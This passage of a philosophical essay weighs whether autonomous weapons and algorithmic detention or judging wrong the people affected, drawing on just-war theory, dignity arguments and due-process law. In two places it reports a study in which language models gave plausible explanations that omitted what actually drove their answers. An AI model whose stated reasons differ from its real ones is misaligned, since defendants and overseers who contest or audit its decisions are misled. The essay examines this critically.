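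Purves and colleagues claim only a strong pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, which a large enough reduction in mistaken killings could outweigh. Suppose a commander can send either a conscientious soldier who wrongly kills three people in every hundred attacks or a sociopath who wrongly kills one. If he sends the conscientious soldier, two more innocent people die, and in return the other killings are done by someone with better motives. I would not want to explain that choice to the two families, and neither would most commanders. The reason may be strong enough to decide between equally accurate killers, but it seems weak compared with saving innocent lives.

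### Bad reasons and missing ones

A machine can't have bad motives either, so, as Skerker and colleagues point out, concern about motives would be a reason to replace soldiers if most of them killed from evil ones. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) thinks it morally preferable to send weapons that can't act for the wrong reason, even though he allows that regular troops are likely to act for the right one, because nothing guarantees that they will. Only ideal troops would be preferable to machines because of their reasons, and even that preference could be outweighed if machines saved lives. The survey of American soldiers in Iraq that Arkin relied on suggests that real troops fall far short of that ideal.

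Young's conclusion depends on how we judge a killing done for no reason. Suppose that, of 100 lawful killings, troops carry out 80 for the right reasons, 15 out of habit and five out of hatred, while a machine carries out all 100 for no reason. If only hatred makes a lawful killing worse, the troops' record has five defects and the machine's has none, so Young is right. If the lack of right reasons is also a defect, the troops' record has 20 defects and the machine's has 100. The machine's record would then be better only if hatred were more than 17 times as bad as indifference, because the machine carries out 85 more indifferent killings than the troops, who carry out five hateful ones. So the dispute is about whether the sociopath's lawful killings are defective at all, and the machine's defenders can reasonably doubt that they are.

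James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues more bluntly that there is very good reason to think the argument unsound, even when applied to machines that make moral decisions as well as people do. Its most vulnerable premise looks to be that an agent's reasons affect whether an act is permissible. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon separates an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is what the agent's reasons show about him and his relations with other people. Suppose a guard correctly identifies an attacker and shoots him, but does so because he hates the man's nationality. If he had held fire, five people would have died. It would be absurd to tell him to wait until he had a better motive. The shot was permissible, but his reason for it shows something ugly about him, and the army should probably remove him from guard duty.

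On Scanlon's view, the gun's lack of reasons doesn't make its shooting impermissible. The gun has no attitudes for the shot to reveal, though the commander's choice to install it may reveal a lot about his. But Scanlon also accepts that meaning sometimes affects what is permissible. A man who visits a lonely neighbour only because he hopes to inherit her house may do only what a friend would do on each visit, yet he wrongs her by pretending to be a friend, because a friend is supposed to care about her. Purves and colleagues could say that killing is similar, so that a person facing lethal force has a claim to a certain attitude in whoever uses it. They would then have to show why the target has that claim, which requires an account of what we owe the people we harm.

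### Scruples and language models

Eggert uses the term "moral receptiveness" for what a person might bring to such a decision. It includes noticing the morally important features of a situation and reasoning about how they bear on one another, even in circumstances the agent hasn't been trained for. It also includes wanting to get the decision right. Somebody who can save only one of two drowning people ought to find the choice hard, because one will die whichever she chooses. An agent who found it easy would be missing something, even if she chose correctly. Eggert leaves open where moral receptiveness matters, though she thinks a defendant may have a decisive interest in being sentenced by someone who has it, while nobody needs it to sort recycling.

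A guard at the gate with three-tenths of a second to react can have scruples only after the shot, when they may still lead him to report a mistake or ask for a brighter light. Receptiveness has a much larger role in the detention case, because a judge who is troubled by a decision can postpone it.

Language models make it harder to say that machines lack all of this. The weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind were narrow systems that could not discuss a case. Davidovic's software agent, which tries to work out which truck holds the hostage, can give reasons for its answer. It might also change its answer if the commander mentions that one of the reports came from a known liar, which looks like responding to a reason. To find out whether it is, we would need to know whether the reasons an agent gives are the ones that determined its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023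 by giving language models sample questions arranged so that the correct answer was always option A. The models often went on to choose A for new questions, and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Newer models may do better, and people have a similar weakness. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right, but never gave its position as a reason.

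An agent whose explanations were always accurate would still not satisfy everybody. Skerker and colleagues think that acting for a reason probably requires consciousness, because beliefs and desires do. Madock says in a footnote that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though the reasons are hard to determine and not like ours. Part of this disagreement is about words. For many military purposes, it might be enough for the machine to behave as if it had reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because robots that have to tell friend from foe will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should want them to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A robot that became more careful after an angry inquiry would be safer, whether or not it felt remorse.

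The rest of the disagreement is about whether anything matters to the machine. Madock argues that a machine capable of human-level moral reasoning would deserve full moral consideration. An army would then have no more right to risk the machine's life than a soldier's, which would remove much of the point of building it. He presents this as a paradox about responsibility, but it applies equally to a machine with scruples. This is awkward for the machine's critics, because engineers could meet the objection of Purves and colleagues only by creating a new being that deserves full moral consideration and sending it to war.

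### Aiming at a person

Discussions of the claims of the person harmed usually start with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre", published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why some acts are wrong even when they would shorten a war. He argued that hostility is a relation between people, so it must be "aimed at him as a subject" and respond to something about him that explains it. In one of his examples, a passenger argues with a taxi driver about an excessive fare. It would be out of place to mock the driver's accent or let down his tyres, even if that got the fare reduced, because neither has anything to do with the quarrel. Shooting a man who is throwing grenades at you can meet Nagel's standard because you are responding to what he is doing, but killing his family to make him stop does not.

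Sparrow applies this to autonomous weapons. In his reading of Nagel, a soldier who asks whether somebody is a civilian acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges that person's humanity. When a machine picks the target, nobody does this. Sparrow suggests that, at the deepest level, nobody has decided that this person should be killed.

He then raises a good objection to his own argument. A robot is not a person, so perhaps it is only a tool, and the officer who launches it does the killing. The relationship Nagel requires would then hold between her and the people she means to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow grants that this may be the better description of many autonomous weapons. But he also notes that the more advocates praise these weapons for making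 complex decisions unaided, the harder it is to see the weapons as tools that merely carry out somebody's intentions.

Nagel's argument can even support autonomous weapons. He objected to cruel weapons such as napalm and flamethrowers because they attack the man and not just the soldier. Skerker and colleagues reply that a bullet from an autonomous gun causes no extra suffering, and that a weapon that never hit civilians would do better than soldiers at meeting Nagel's demand to aim only at the enemy's military capacity.

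Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies partly decide what counts as mutilation. In the same way, he argues, widespread revulsion at the idea of robots killing people shows that using them expresses disrespect. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than critics might like. One weakness is that if people got used to autonomous weapons, the disrespect would fade even though the weapons hadn't changed. Another is that people are presumably revolted because they already think there is something wrong with being killed by a robot. If they are mistaken about that, it would be odd for their revulsion to make it wrong.

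Madock tries to refute the arguments from respect and from right reasons with one example, a war in which robots fight only other robots, in an area with no civilians. Such a war would be permissible because nobody would die, but he says both arguments imply that it is wrong. Neither does, because the first is about respect for the people a weapon attacks and the second is about decisions over life and death, and this war involves no such people or decisions. Madock also makes the more general claim that suffering and death are what make war wrong, but Nagel denied that they are the only things that do.

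### Dignity

Human rights lawyers tend to phrase the objection in terms of dignity. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns asks two questions about these weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". He had raised both in 2013, when, as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he urged states to suspend work on such weapons. The first question is whether a machine's targeting would comply with the law of war at least as well as a human's. Heyns does not demand perfect compliance, because he regards human compliance as appallingly low, and he acknowledges that better targeting could save many lives. But he holds that, even then, a machine without meaningful human control would violate the rights to life and dignity. He calls such killing "death by algorithm". In a 2016 chapter, he argued that victims lose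 their dignity because they become merely targets, who cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side.

If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and machines would wrongly kill two, it is hard to see how the right to life alone could favour the soldiers, unless it also protects people against the way they die. So the objection to machines has to rest mostly on dignity, which is a notoriously vague idea. The version about appealing to somebody's humanity is more definite than most, but few victims of modern war could ever make such an appeal, since nobody can plead with the crew of a bomber.

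Peter Asaro's version fits courts better. In a 2012 article that Skerker and colleagues quote, he argues that people cannot automate laws with rich moral content, because such laws are written for people to interpret. He says the right to due process includes a right to "make an appeal to informed human rationality and understanding". A defendant can use that right, and would lose it if a machine decided his case. A soldier under fire never had that right, so Asaro's argument is much weaker against the gun than against the detention machine.

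### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of why the target's complaint is against the machine in particular. They begin with the police. Everyone has a duty to help protect other people's rights, and just institutions such as police forces do much of the protecting. People meet part of this duty by giving up certain rights to the institutions' officials. An officer who competently follows due process therefore doesn't wrong a suspect by arresting him, though a stranger who did the same would.

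A similar exchange takes place in war. Soldiers on each side have duties to protect their own country. No authority can settle which country is in the right, so a rule that let only the just side fight would be useless. Skerker and colleagues therefore model each soldier as giving up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, provided that they obey the rules of war, in return for permission to attack them on the same terms. They call this the martial contract, though nobody actually signs one. It is meant to explain how two soldiers can try to kill each other without either wronging the other.

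People can cede rights of this kind only to somebody capable of bearing duties. Skerker and colleagues set demanding conditions for this, including an appreciation of the value of human life. A person learns what life is worth to somebody else by having her own projects and knowing that she will die. A machine can't die and has nothing to lose, so it can follow moral rules only in the way that it follows the rules of a game. It therefore can't hold a permission to kill, and an officer who holds one can't pass it on to the machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her finances may not send them to another firm. An officer who sends a machine against enemy soldiers breaks the contract, and a wounded soldier can reasonably resent him for it.

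This explains how a killing that would be permissible for a soldier could wrong the target when a machine carries it out. Skerker and colleagues draw the surprising conclusion that soldiers would also be wronged by an army of sociopaths who enjoy killing, because sociopaths can't bear duties either. If one of two soldiers in a trench were such a sociopath, whether killing an enemy wronged him would depend on which of them fired, even if the bullets were identical and no one could tell the difference. Skerker and colleagues accept that a soldier needs only the capacity to act for moral reasons and doesn't have to use it. A well-drilled soldier therefore doesn't wrong his target merely by firing without thinking, but it is not obvious why a capacity he doesn't use should matter to the man he kills.

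A deeper difficulty is that people can lose a right without the contract. McMahan and others who reject the moral equality of combatants think a person becomes liable to defensive killing through what he does. If the man running at the gate is about to murder five people, he has lost his right not to be stopped, and it is hard to see why he would keep it against only some means of stopping him. We don't think a murderer is wronged when a falling tree saves his victim. On this view, an actual attacker isn't wronged when the gun stops him. Skerker and colleagues leave the full defence of moral equality for elsewhere. They use the contract mainly to explain why so many people, especially soldiers, find these weapons grotesque, and say it could explain the aversion even if the doctrine behind it were false.

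### Sparing someone you may kill

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) discusses two soldiers who chose not to shoot an enemy. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, spared a soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, because the man seemed to him a fellow creature and not a fascist. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, held his fire after watching an Austrian officer light a cigarette. Neither enemy had surrendered, so the law of war permitted both shots, and a machine that fires whenever the law allows would have fired at both men.

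Mercy in this sense means sparing a person, for his own sake, a harm that one is permitted to do him. Skerker and colleagues describe something close to this when they include, among the abilities of a morally mature person, the ability to consider whether to use a right. For example, a landlord might delay evicting a seriously ill tenant who has fallen behind with the rent. They set this ability aside when they discuss machines because they are trying to settle whether a machine has any right to kill.

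The argument from mercy doesn't show that the machine wrongs anybody. Nobody has a right to mercy, because what we have a right to is justice, so the man holding up his trousers would have had no complaint if Orwell had fired. If he faced a machine, he would lose the chance of being spared. Engineers could restore that chance by making the gun hold fire at random in two cases out of a hundred, but this would not be mercy, because the gun would not be sparing anyone for his own sake. A commander could show real mercy in advance by ordering the gun not to fire at men who are washing or eating, but he would be unlikely to think of a man holding up his trousers.

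Someone who shows mercy must also bear at least some of the burden of it. A guard who lets a real attacker through the gate out of pity risks the lives of the people inside. The argument from mercy is therefore weak against weapons that guard a gate, and stronger against weapons that hunt soldiers who are not threatening anyone. Judges are somewhere in between. A judge might release a man to be with his dying mother even though he will probably offend again, and a stranger may be harmed as a result. The judge may also find it easier to pity defendants who remind her of her own sons. Still, a court in which nobody could show such mercy would lose something, even if its results improved.

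### Shells, mines and smarter mines

An objection to autonomous weapons has a problem if it also condemns artillery, since almost nobody thinks artillery is wrong in itself. A gunner shells people she has never seen, and the shell has no reasons for landing where it does. Purves and colleagues can answer that the gunner, not the shell, chooses whom to attack, and she can do so for good reasons. Skerker and colleagues say much the same about an officer who fires missiles from a submarine. However far away he is, he has made the targeting decision himself and can grapple with its weight.

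Mines are a harder case. Whoever lays a mine doesn't choose its victim, who is just the next person to step on it. Suppose engineers invent a mine that recognises soldiers and spares children. Purves and colleagues accept that there would be a serious pro tanto objection to the new mine that doesn't apply to the old one, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill. They add that killing civilians, as the old mine does, is likely to be a worse fault, so the new one could still be an improvement overall. That verdict is sensible, but it is strange that giving a mine the ability to spare children should introduce any moral defect.

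Mines are also a problem for the martial contract. If soldiers can cede their right not to be killed by a mine to the engineer who lays it, they can presumably cede their right not to be killed by an automated gun to the commander who uses it. Skerker and colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon has an intermediate kind of agency. It makes enough of the decision that the commander can't count as having targeted the victim, but it lacks what it would need to hold a permission of its own. This reply depends on there being such a middle position, and a defender of the gun will say that a machine without moral agency is just a complicated mine. Sparrow warns that this comparison may weaken the defender's case, because many people are uneasy about mines too. Most states have joined a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but mainly because mines go on killing and maiming civilians for decades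 after a war, which is an objection to their results.

### Arrests and speeding fines

Nagel was writing about war, but his principle applies easily to the police. An officer who arrests a man for what he has done is responding to him, while a city that detains him because people with similar records often offend is responding mostly to other people. The complaint is about the evidence, so it applies whether a judge or a machine reads the records.

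The martial contract is based on a theory of policing, so it should apply directly to the detention machine. Residents have ceded to police officers and judges the right not to be held, and, as in the accountant's example, the court may not pass its permission on to software. If so, the machine wrongs all 2,000 people it detains, including the 600 who would have offended. A defender could answer that people cede these rights only to officials who do their job competently, and that the judges fail this condition because they detain four harmless people for every future offender.

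The theory also seems to rule out automated decisions that few people object to. A speed camera can photograph a car, read its number plate and send the owner a fine before any official has looked at the picture. The camera can't appreciate the value of human life, and it has no more capacity for duties than the gun has. Yet few people would say that a correct fine disrespects a driver who was speeding. Skerker and colleagues could say that fines are too trivial to need the same protection, or that the driver can appeal to a person. The first reply fits common sense, but their account of who can hold a permission doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If they give the second reply, they accept that a machine can make the initial decision as long as a person is available afterwards. That would help to justify the detention machine but not the gun, because an appeal can't help a man who has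 already been shot.

### Which would the target choose?

Suppose that human sentries spare 20 of every 1,000 enemy soldiers they could lawfully shoot, but wrongly shoot 50 of every 1,000 who try to surrender. A machine spares none of those it could lawfully shoot, but wrongly shoots only 10 of every 1,000 who try to surrender. A soldier who thinks he is equally likely to be a lawful target or to try to surrender has a better chance of surviving against the machine, because it shoots 20 more per 1,000 in the first group but 40 fewer in the second. If he would choose to face the machine, it is odd to say that the other side shows him respect by sending men.

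Sparrow considers a real version of this argument, the historian Brian Williams's claim that people in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls the appeal to their preference a red herring, because people who must choose between two ways of being put in danger, for a war they probably did nothing to start, have not given meaningful consent to either. He also does not think that a soldier could justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other soldiers usually kill three.

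He is right that the villagers' preference doesn't justify attacking them, but it may still affect how an army should attack if it attacks anyway. A kidnapper can't defend himself by saying that his prisoner preferred the room with a window, but he makes things worse if he puts her in the cellar out of respect for her dignity. Similarly, the villagers' preference counts against the idea that using the machine is the disrespectful option.

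In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons by asking whether they redistribute the risks of war fairly, rather than simply counting lives. They think some could. This is a better test than asking one person what he would choose, because soldiers and villagers may want different things. For example, villagers would reject a machine that spared more surrendering soldiers by killing more farmers, even though soldiers would accept it.

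Supporters of the argument from dignity can reply that dignity is not always the individual's to give away. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing, in which customers at a nightclub threw a man in protective clothing onto a mattress. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, had agreed to it and wanted to keep the work. He took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which ruled against him in 2002. If dignity works like this in war, a machine could violate the dignity of a soldier who would rather face it than human soldiers. But the harm from overriding his choice could be much greater than the loss of a job, since some of the soldiers who preferred the safer machine would die if men were sent in its place.

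## Procedural justice and the right to a human decision

A soldier may prefer to face whichever enemy makes fewer mistakes, but a defendant may also care about how a court decides his case. Suppose one of the 600 people the city's machine correctly detains admits years later that he would have stabbed somebody. The machine made no mistake about him, so any complaint he still has must be that nobody heard his side or told him why the city was locking him up. Procedural justice covers such complaints, and people disagree about whether they matter apart from the mistakes a better procedure would prevent.

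### Cakes, trials and lotteries

John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair result would be and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. For example, if several people should share a cake equally, the person who cuts it can take the last slice. He will cut equal slices because the others would otherwise leave him the smallest. In imperfect procedural justice, people know what the right result would be, but no procedure guarantees it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but even a careful court sometimes gets this wrong. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the result, so whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of their money is fair.

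The detention case resembles the trial. If the right result is to detain the people who would commit a violent offence and release everybody else, the judges and the machine both fall well short. But a DNA test can reveal a wrongful conviction, and no similar test can reveal a needless detention. The standard is also more doubtful than the one for a trial, because meeting it means detaining people for offences they haven't yet committed.

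Procedure sometimes matters for its own sake. Suppose 300 defendants have exactly the same score, the jail has room for 200, and the city draws lots. No list of 200 names is the right one, so only the draw can make the result fair. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. An official who skips the draw and writes down 200 names wrongs the people on his list, even if a draw could have produced the same names. Trials and bail hearings are imperfect procedures for finding a right answer, so it seems natural to choose whichever option makes the fewest mistakes, which here is the machine. It is harder to say whether procedure also matters for its own sake in these cases.

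### What a hearing is worth

On the instrumental view, hearings are valuable because they prevent errors. The US Supreme Court came close to this view in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The court disagreed and told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

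Suppose the city considers giving each of the machine's 2,000 detainees a $200 hearing, for a total of $400,000. The hearings would free 70 of the 1,400 harmless detainees and, by mistake, 20 of the 600 who would offend. If a needless detention and a violent offence each do $50,000 of harm, the hearings prevent a net $2.5 million of harm, well above their cost. If an offence does $250,000 of harm, the hearings prevent $3.5 million of harm but cause $5 million, so the city shouldn't hold the hearings even if they cost nothing.

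On either set of figures, the calculation assigns no value to the other 1,910 hearings, because they changed nothing. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made this criticism soon after the decision, objecting that the court treated accuracy as the sole purpose of procedural protections. On the intrinsic view, the city owes a hearing and reasons to every detainee, including the man who would have stabbed somebody. A consequentialist might add a value for dignity to the calculation, but that would not make the hearing a right.

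The test also has trouble weighing costs and benefits when a machine makes the decisions. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that it is badly suited to comparing the high fixed cost of working out a computer system's logic with the benefit, accumulated over many cases, of correcting wrong decisions. Suppose an expert could find a fault in the detention machine for $300,000, and the fault causes 100 needless detentions a year. No single defendant's freedom is worth that much on the city's scale, so a court that considers the defendants one at a time will refuse to pay the expert every time, even though the 100 detentions together do $5 million of harm each year. Citron adds that officials at hearings tend to presume that the computer is right, so a hearing without an expert may not help the defendant much.

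### Why the judge should be human

Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, combines the right to a hearing with the separate right to a human judge. He holds that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process should include the chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and the ability to appeal. He finds much of this in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about pupils suspended from school for up to ten days. The Supreme Court held that a school must tell such a pupil what he is accused of and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and let him give his side.

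A machine might provide some version of the hearing, the explanation and the appeal, so requiring a human needs its own defence. Pasquale takes one from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy judgment should be "role-reversible". The judge should be someone who could have been in the dock, which rules out a machine because it can't be jailed. They think this is valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. But many judges are very unlikely ever to be in the position of the people they sentence. The principle also rests on citizens governing themselves, so it offers little to the man at the gate of a foreign army's post.

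Pasquale also thinks that people should not be able to sell these rights. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine watch their social media accounts and end their benefits without appeal. A claimant who needs the money may reasonably accept. But if most claimants accept, officials may start to suspect the others of hiding something, so people who accept can make it harder for others to refuse.

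In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas challenges the case for machine judges where it looks strongest. He sets aside mercy and democracy and considers only whether officials' decisions match the law people were told to follow, which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller called congruence. Human judges often do badly at this. In one study of the American asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. The law professor Eugene Volokh concludes that if a machine's opinions persuade a panel of legal experts at least as well as human judges' opinions do, how it produced them doesn't matter.

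Tasioulas thinks it matters how a decision is reached, since a decision should match the law *because* it is the law. He describes a system that learned to tell pictures of wolves from huskies by relying on whether there was snow in the picture. A court that decided cases from the names of the law firms might likewise reach the lawful result every time, but the litigants would have been lucky. Tasioulas calls this a loss of explainability.

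Tasioulas also thinks a judge can be answerable in a way that a machine can't. She commits herself to the law and to her decision in the case, and she can take responsibility for it to the person it affects. People who design or adopt a machine are answerable too, but to everyone it affects as a group, and often for decisions they didn't foresee. Finally, he values reciprocity, in which officials and citizens guide themselves by the same rules and recognise each other as doing so. He suggests these values help explain why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose.

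One objection is that real judges fall short of these ideals, since they get tired and some of their reasons are rationalisations. Tasioulas answers that human judgment at least makes it possible to achieve the ideals, so people can hope for them. That possibility does little for a defendant whose bail hearing lasts four minutes, but the city could hire more judges and lengthen the hearings, whereas giving a machine more time wouldn't make it answerable. Tasioulas accepts that gains in consistency and efficiency may outweigh the losses from replacing human judgment in particular settings.

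Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from a more practical interest, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People can't easily leave institutions such as courts and welfare offices, where officials have power over them. To look after their interests, people need to know which rules apply, what justifies them, and how they led to a particular decision. A defendant who knows that missing a court date will raise his score can make sure to turn up. If the record lists his brother's missed date as his own, he can say so.

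This argument does not require a human judge. A decision made with a published points system could be easier to explain than one made by a judge who goes by her feeling about the defendant, although a complex machine's decision might be harder to explain than either. The argument also applies to the gate, but there the explanation has to come in advance, because a man who has read on a sign what the gun will fire at can avoid being shot, and a court's later explanation to his family comes too late for that.

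### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) offers the fullest argument that nobody has a general right to a human decision. He first specifies what the right would have to require. People choose a machine's data, design and purpose, so humans are always involved somewhere. The right therefore adds something only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified the person. Huq then considers four possible grounds for such a right.

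The simplest ground for a right to a human decision is accuracy. Huq answers that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, such as predicting who will offend on bail. If a machine's mistakes fall more heavily on one racial group, that is a serious problem, but going back to judges who make more mistakes doesn't solve it.

A second ground is the interest of the person the decision affects. Huq doubts that taking part has much value for its own sake, since most defendants let a lawyer speak for them. He also denies that human judges are always better for people's dignity. It can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger discuss your failings in public and rank you in a few minutes, perhaps out of dislike, and a machine might spare you that.

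The harder cases are those in which the person has information that the machine lacks. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that other people, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal against correct decisions, and some of them will win. Wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than innocence is. When an appeal wrongly succeeds, it may harm somebody else, such as a needier applicant or the victim of a crime. Huq therefore prefers to correct the data and audit the system, which would help everyone it misclassifies.

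That would be a good way to run a housing office, but it offers little to a person in a cell now. Huq says the most relevant question is whether a flawed system classified Taylor, rather than whether it made a mistake in her case, and he points out that criminal courts knowingly accept some wrongful convictions. But those courts also let each convicted person appeal, and nobody treats their general accuracy as a reason to dismiss an innocent prisoner's complaint.

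A third ground for the right may be that the state must give reasons for its actions, or treat each person as an individual. Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons, for example when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. This repeats the argument for advance deliberation, and it has the same difficulty with cases the designers didn't foresee. As for individual treatment, a machine can use facts about the person, and judges often rely on generalisations. Huq mentions a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft, because the law treated people as objects. The defence minister would have had to give the order, so requiring a human decision did not make the force compatible with dignity.

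The last ground is the effect on society as a whole. If decisions become cheaper, the state may make more of them. Large organisations may gain power over everyone else, and the law may stop developing because no judge rethinks it. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks that scattered individuals with a right to appeal can do little about them. He suggests that if keeping humans involved would slow the spread of lethal drone strikes without seriously harming the war effort, there might plausibly be an obligation to keep them involved. That obligation would depend on the number of strikes, not on what anyone owes a particular target.

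Huq tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. His sense of "well-calibrated" includes sound training data, ordinary industry standards of performance, and compliance with due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense, in which a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk of offending go on to offend. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees with Huq and thinks people may one day demand machine decisions where machines do better.

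Huq's proposal has two limits that matter for force. First, he thinks machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical element, including many of the questions that trials settle. Deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify locking a man up, or shooting him, is surely ethical, so his argument gives much more support to using a machine to estimate the risk than to letting it act on the estimate. Second, to show that the machine is badly calibrated, a defendant would need an expert and somebody to hear the evidence, so Huq's right needs a procedure of its own.

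### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Language models can now also generate the reasons for a decision. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a model analyse transcripts and documents in unemployment appeals and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

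Volokh deliberately asks a machine judge only for reasons that support its result, not for an explanation of why it reached that result. Tasioulas calls such reasons "a fool's gold version" if they played no part in the decision. This is a practical worry because Turpin and colleagues found language models giving plausible explanations that left out what had influenced the models.

The machine's stated reason for detaining the defendant with the brother is that he missed a court date. He proves that he didn't, and the machine still detains him, now on the ground that he has no steady job. If the court date never affected his score, he spent his hearing on an argument that could not have helped him. He would have been better off with no reasons, because he might then have asked for the real ones.

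Judges also give reasons that did not produce their decisions, but this is often easier to detect in a machine. If the stated reason for a detention is a missed court date, an engineer can delete the date from the file and run the program again. If the score stays the same, the missed date had no effect on it. This test isn't possible with a judge, because she would remember the case. A court could also adopt a rule that a detention ends if its stated reason turns out to be false, unless a new hearing finds another. Defendants could then benefit from disputing a generated reason, even if it had not produced the original decision.

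Such a rule would not satisfy Pasquale, who thinks a legal decision should reflect somebody's real engagement with the case. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister relied on a summary of the objections, and the judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. By that standard, the Nevada referee has to do more than check the model's draft for mistakes, which seems hard to do in five minutes. But Pasquale makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes. He would allow an automatic ticket for a driver filmed running a red light, as long as the driver can readily appeal to a person. The same exception fits speed cameras, and it makes the need for a human depend partly on what is at stake.

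### Before the shot and after the arrest

Police officers often use force first and let a court consider it afterwards. In the United States, a judge must normally decide within 48 hours whether there was probable cause for a warrantless arrest. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the authorities to bring an arrested person promptly before a judge, and in 1988 the European Court of Human Rights held that four days and six hours was too long. A machine that held people overnight would fit this pattern fairly well, because they would get a hearing once a judge could see them.

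Holding someone for months is different. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges detain defendants before trial because they are dangerous, but it relied partly on the law's safeguards. The defendant has a lawyer, can testify and question witnesses, and receives written reasons from a judge. If the city's machine detained people for four months and allowed appeals only afterwards, an appeal that succeeded in the third month would come too late to prevent most of the harm. The review would also have to be automatic, because Huq's point about who appeals suggests that the people who most need it might never ask.

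After a killing, the state can only investigate. The European Court of Human Rights held in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) that the right to life requires an effective investigation when agents of the state kill somebody. An investigation can benefit other people by clearing the dead man's name, supporting his family's claim to compensation, and leading the army to correct the gun before it shoots anyone else, but it comes too late to benefit him.

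However, a human guard wouldn't give the runner a hearing either. The nearest thing to one is a warning. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on the use of force, police officers must identify themselves and warn people before shooting, early enough for the warning to have an effect, unless waiting would be too dangerous or clearly pointless. A warning lets the man know what he seems to be doing wrong and gives him a chance to answer by stopping. Engineers could easily make the gun sound an alarm and wait three seconds. If there isn't time for that, a guard wouldn't have time to listen to him either. Procedural justice therefore gives the commander strong reasons to provide signs, warnings and investigations, but it is a weak argument for replacing the gun with a guard at this gate. It would be a much stronger argument against an army using a machine to choose people to kill from a list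 over several weeks, because somebody would have time to examine the evidence against each of them.

### What people think is fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether ordinary people object to machine judges. In two experiments, participants read about legal proceedings and rated their fairness. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI system, whether the parties had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. Other things being equal, participants thought human judges were fairer. But the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret, and in some conditions participants thought the AI proceeding was no less fair than a human one. Their preference for human judges was related more to how accurate and thorough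 they expected the decision to be than to distinctively human qualities. If that is right, many people who say they want a human judge hold something closer to the instrumental view than to Tasioulas's.

Other studies differ on how large the preference is. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands about decisions in the media, health care and the courts, and found that respondents often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. In two experiments with 1,822 participants, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people trusted human judges more than an algorithm, even though they recognised that the algorithm would be cheaper and faster. They trusted the algorithm especially little when a case was emotionally complicated. None of the participants in these studies was facing jail, and opinions about a scenario are weak evidence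 of how a defendant would feel in court. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami said that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew that the human might make more errors, though this is an observation, not an experiment.

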